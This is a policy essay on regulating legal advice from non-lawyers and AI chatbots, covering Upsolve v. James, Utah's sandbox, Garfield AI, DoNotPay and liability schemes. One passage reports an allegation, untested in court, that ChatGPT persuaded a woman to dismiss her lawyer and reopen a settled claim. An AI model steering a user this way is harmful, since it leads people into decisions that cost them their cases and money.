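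Critics reply that lawyers wrote the rules and benefit from them, because the rules keep cheaper competitors out. Bibas, the appeals judge who expects AI to democratise legal help, calls this a monopoly in the title of his article. The objection is persuasive for simple divorces and wills, where cheaper advisers could take business from lawyers. It is less persuasive for a lawsuit over a $600 debt, which few lawyers would defend for any fee the debtor could pay. In such cases the rules protect hardly any lawyer's income, but they still prevent others from helping.

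The law in England and Wales reserves a short list of tasks for authorised people, including conducting court cases and some work on property and estates, but anyone may give general legal advice. Charity advisers at Citizens Advice and National Debtline can therefore legally give advice that could be a crime to give in much of the United States. Their record shows that a country can have a large free advice service without staffing it with lawyers. It does not show that advice from just anyone would be safe, because these advisers have training, supervisors and written guidance.

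### Upsolve v. James

Upsolve, a nonprofit known for its free bankruptcy software, tried something similar in New York. It planned to train people who were not lawyers, including John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the Bronx, to advise neighbours sued over debts. The advice would be free and would cover only whether and how to reply to the lawsuit, using a short standard form that the state provides. Because this meant applying the law to the facts of one person's case, it counted as practising law. In January 2022, Upsolve and Udo-Okon sued the state's attorney general, Letitia James, to stop her from enforcing the rules against them.

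They relied on the constitutional right to free speech, so the outcome depended on how strictly a court should examine the licensing rules. Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The state must then show that the law is closely tailored to a compelling purpose, and few laws pass. For laws that are neutral about content, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, under which the state needs only an important purpose and a rule that does not restrict much more speech than necessary.

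In May 2022, a federal district judge applied strict scrutiny and issued a preliminary injunction that let the programme go ahead while the case continued. In September 2025, the federal appeals court for New York cancelled the injunction. It agreed that the rules restricted Upsolve's speech but considered them content-neutral, so it sent the case back to the district court to apply a less strict test. The appeals court did not decide whether New York's rules pass that test for this programme.

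The answer should depend on what happens to debtors without the programme. A debtor might lose a good defence because a volunteer told her to tick the wrong box, but many debtors never reply and lose every defence. Unless the volunteers draw people away from better help, they could make quite a few mistakes and still leave debtors better off on average. New York's interest in protecting consumers is much stronger where people would otherwise see a lawyer.

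A ruling for Upsolve would not automatically cover chatbots, since its volunteers are identifiable people who follow a guide to a single form. For now, the rules restrain careful organisations more than careless ones. Upsolve asked a court for permission before it advised anyone. Beagle+, the Canadian chatbot whose answers lawyers review, does not tell users what to do, while general chatbots routinely apply the law to a user's facts and draft letters, then add a line about consulting a lawyer.

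### Permission in advance or penalties afterwards

Regulators have tried several alternatives to a simple ban.

| Route | What it requires | When someone checks |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's sandbox | Permission from a court office, and regular data on services and complaints | Before launch and afterwards |
| English authorisation of Garfield AI | Solicitors who answer for the system, and insurance | Before launch and afterwards |
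| US order against DoNotPay | Evidence for what the company advertises | After customers have paid |
| New York's chatbot bill | No legal advice from chatbots, with a right to sue | After the advice |

In 2020, Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox that lets approved businesses offer legal services in ways the ordinary rules forbid, such as with owners or advisers who are not lawyers. An office of the court monitors the results, and its published reports have shown roughly one complaint of harm for every several thousand services.

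That is reassuring about obvious harm, such as fraud or missed filings, but less so about bad advice, because people must recognise a mistake before they can complain. If there were one complaint for every 5,000 services, and only one harmed customer in 50 complained, the true rate of harm would be one in 100, the same as the share of harmful answers auditors found in Nevada's court chatbot. Many of the approved businesses also employed lawyers, so Utah's figures are weak evidence about software that works alone. A regulator could learn more by having experts grade a random sample of the advice.

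In 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield AI as the first law firm in England to provide its services through AI. The system helps creditors recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court, starting with a reminder letter that costs £2. It needs the client's approval at each step, and the regulator does not let it propose case law, because models are prone to inventing cases. Named solicitors remain responsible for what it produces.

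This arrangement deals with several of the problems above. A client has someone to complain to, the firm is insured, and the ban on case law prevents the most notorious mistake. But authorisation doesn't show how well the system works or how many debts it recovers. Garfield also serves claimants. A plumber with an unpaid invoice may be as short of money as his customer, but cheaper claims also mean that more people have to answer one, and the authorisation doesn't provide them with an equally cheap defence.

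DoNotPay, an American company, sold subscriptions to what it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. An order finalized in early 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop comparing its service to a human lawyer without evidence.

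The order penalised the company for a false promise but left it free to offer legal help. It therefore avoids the main objection to unauthorised practice rules, which is that they forbid good help along with bad. However, advertising law gives users little protection against poor answers from a service that promises little. The Commission also acted only after people had been paying for years.

In March 2026, New York's legislators were considering a stricter bill that would ban generative AI tools from giving legal advice and let people sue the owners of chatbots that did, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. As introduced, the bill was aimed at chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, and an owner could not escape liability just by telling users that they were talking to a machine. Its effect would depend on how courts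 defined advice. If advice included any answer that used a tenant's own dates and sums, the bill would ban most of the answers that make a chatbot more useful than a leaflet.

### Who pays when free advice is wrong

At present, users usually bear the loss when a chatbot gives them wrong legal advice. If a lawyer's careless mistake loses a case, the client can sue for malpractice, and an insurer often covers the loss. English solicitors must carry malpractice insurance, though most American states do not require it. A free chatbot's terms of use generally warn against relying on its answers and limit the company's liability.

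Even without those terms, small losses are rarely worth a lawsuit. In the deposit example, bad advice reduced the tenant's chance of recovering $1,200 from 35% to 20%, an average loss of $180. To recover that loss, she would have to prove that the answer was wrong, that she had followed it, and that she would otherwise have won. She might not have kept the conversation, and a lawyer would be unlikely to take the case for a share of $180.

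In the best-known lawsuit over a chatbot's legal advice, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in early 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence. A woman had settled a disability claim against the insurer with a lawyer's help. According to the insurer, ChatGPT then convinced her to dismiss her lawyer and reopen the dispute. No court had tested these allegations when Bloomberg Government reported the suit in March.

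If the allegations are true, the woman was one of Shah and Levy's switchers. She may have lost more than anyone, since she gave up a finished case for a new one that she had to run herself. Yet any compensation would go to the insurer for its trouble and costs. The suit could still protect other users if it led OpenAI to make ChatGPT more cautious about telling people to dismiss a lawyer. It could also make the chatbot less willing to help someone challenge an unfair settlement, which would benefit insurers.

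Nippon Life also has to show that unauthorised practice rules apply to a company whose software answers questions. Legislators wrote the rules for human advisers, and OpenAI can argue that the user acts for herself because she signs and files the papers. But a person who gave the same advice by email could not avoid the rules by leaving the client to sign.

Product liability offers another way to hold developers responsible, because people can often recover for harm from a dangerously defective product without proving that its maker was careless. *The Case that Will Rewrite AI Laws in Products Liability?* (Austin, 2026) reports that a California court grouped together twelve cases against OpenAI that rely on this kind of argument in February 2026. The cases do not concern legal advice, but if the court treats a chatbot's conversation as a product, people harmed by legal answers could try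 the same argument. However, courts have traditionally been more willing to compensate injuries than purely financial losses.

### Stricter liability and poorer users

Making developers pay for every harmful answer seems fair to the person harmed, but its effect on everyone else depends on who runs the service. The nonprofit chatbot from the earlier cost comparison has 6,000 users and costs $47,400 a year. If, for illustration, it harmed 1% of its users and had to pay $2,000 in compensation and legal fees for each of them, its annual costs would rise by $120,000, to about three and a half times the present amount.

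Now suppose the same chatbot helps one user in 20 get a result worth $1,200 that they would otherwise have missed. Together those 300 people gain $360,000, three times what the others lose. The service is clearly worth having, but the nonprofit receives none of the gain and would have to pay for all the losses. It would probably close, or send every difficult question to lawyers its users cannot afford. Poor users as a group would then be worse off because of a rule meant to protect them.

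Liability might instead lead the nonprofit to improve its chatbot. The safeguards in the New South Wales test reduced serious failures by nearly three-quarters. If similar safeguards reduced harm by the same proportion, they would save the nonprofit about $87,000 a year in compensation. Without liability, a developer has much less reason to add them, because few users would notice the difference.

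Both calculations assume that harmed users make claims. If only one in 20 did, the nonprofit would pay about $6,000 a year, which is too little to close it and perhaps to change its behaviour. A large company could treat that sum as a minor expense. A small charity might still close for fear of one large claim, such as one from a family that lost its home. Liability that depends on individual lawsuits could therefore drive out the services that lawyers check most carefully while leaving general chatbots much as they are.

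A ban on AI legal advice would have a more predictable effect. People with lawyers would lose little, because a lawyer can use AI and take responsibility for the result, so landlords and debt collectors with lawyers would keep their advantage. A tenant without a lawyer would be told to consult one, or would turn to a search summary or a downloadable model that no regulator supervises. The ban would block correct answers about her deadline along with wrong ones.

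A narrower rule could target failures that developers know how to reduce. It might require any service that answers legal questions to ask where the user lives before it states a deadline, to link to the law it relies on, and to refer people who may lose their home to a named local organisation. The rule could limit liability for services that do these things and leave others fully liable. Regulators could use sample questions to test compliance instead of waiting for a harmed tenant to sue.

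Such a rule would still leave some people with losses from wrong answers. An insurance fund could cover those losses if large developers paid into it according to how many people used their products, so that a charity's contribution would be small. Claims would have to be simple enough for people to make without a lawyer, perhaps with the saved conversation and the court's judgment as proof.
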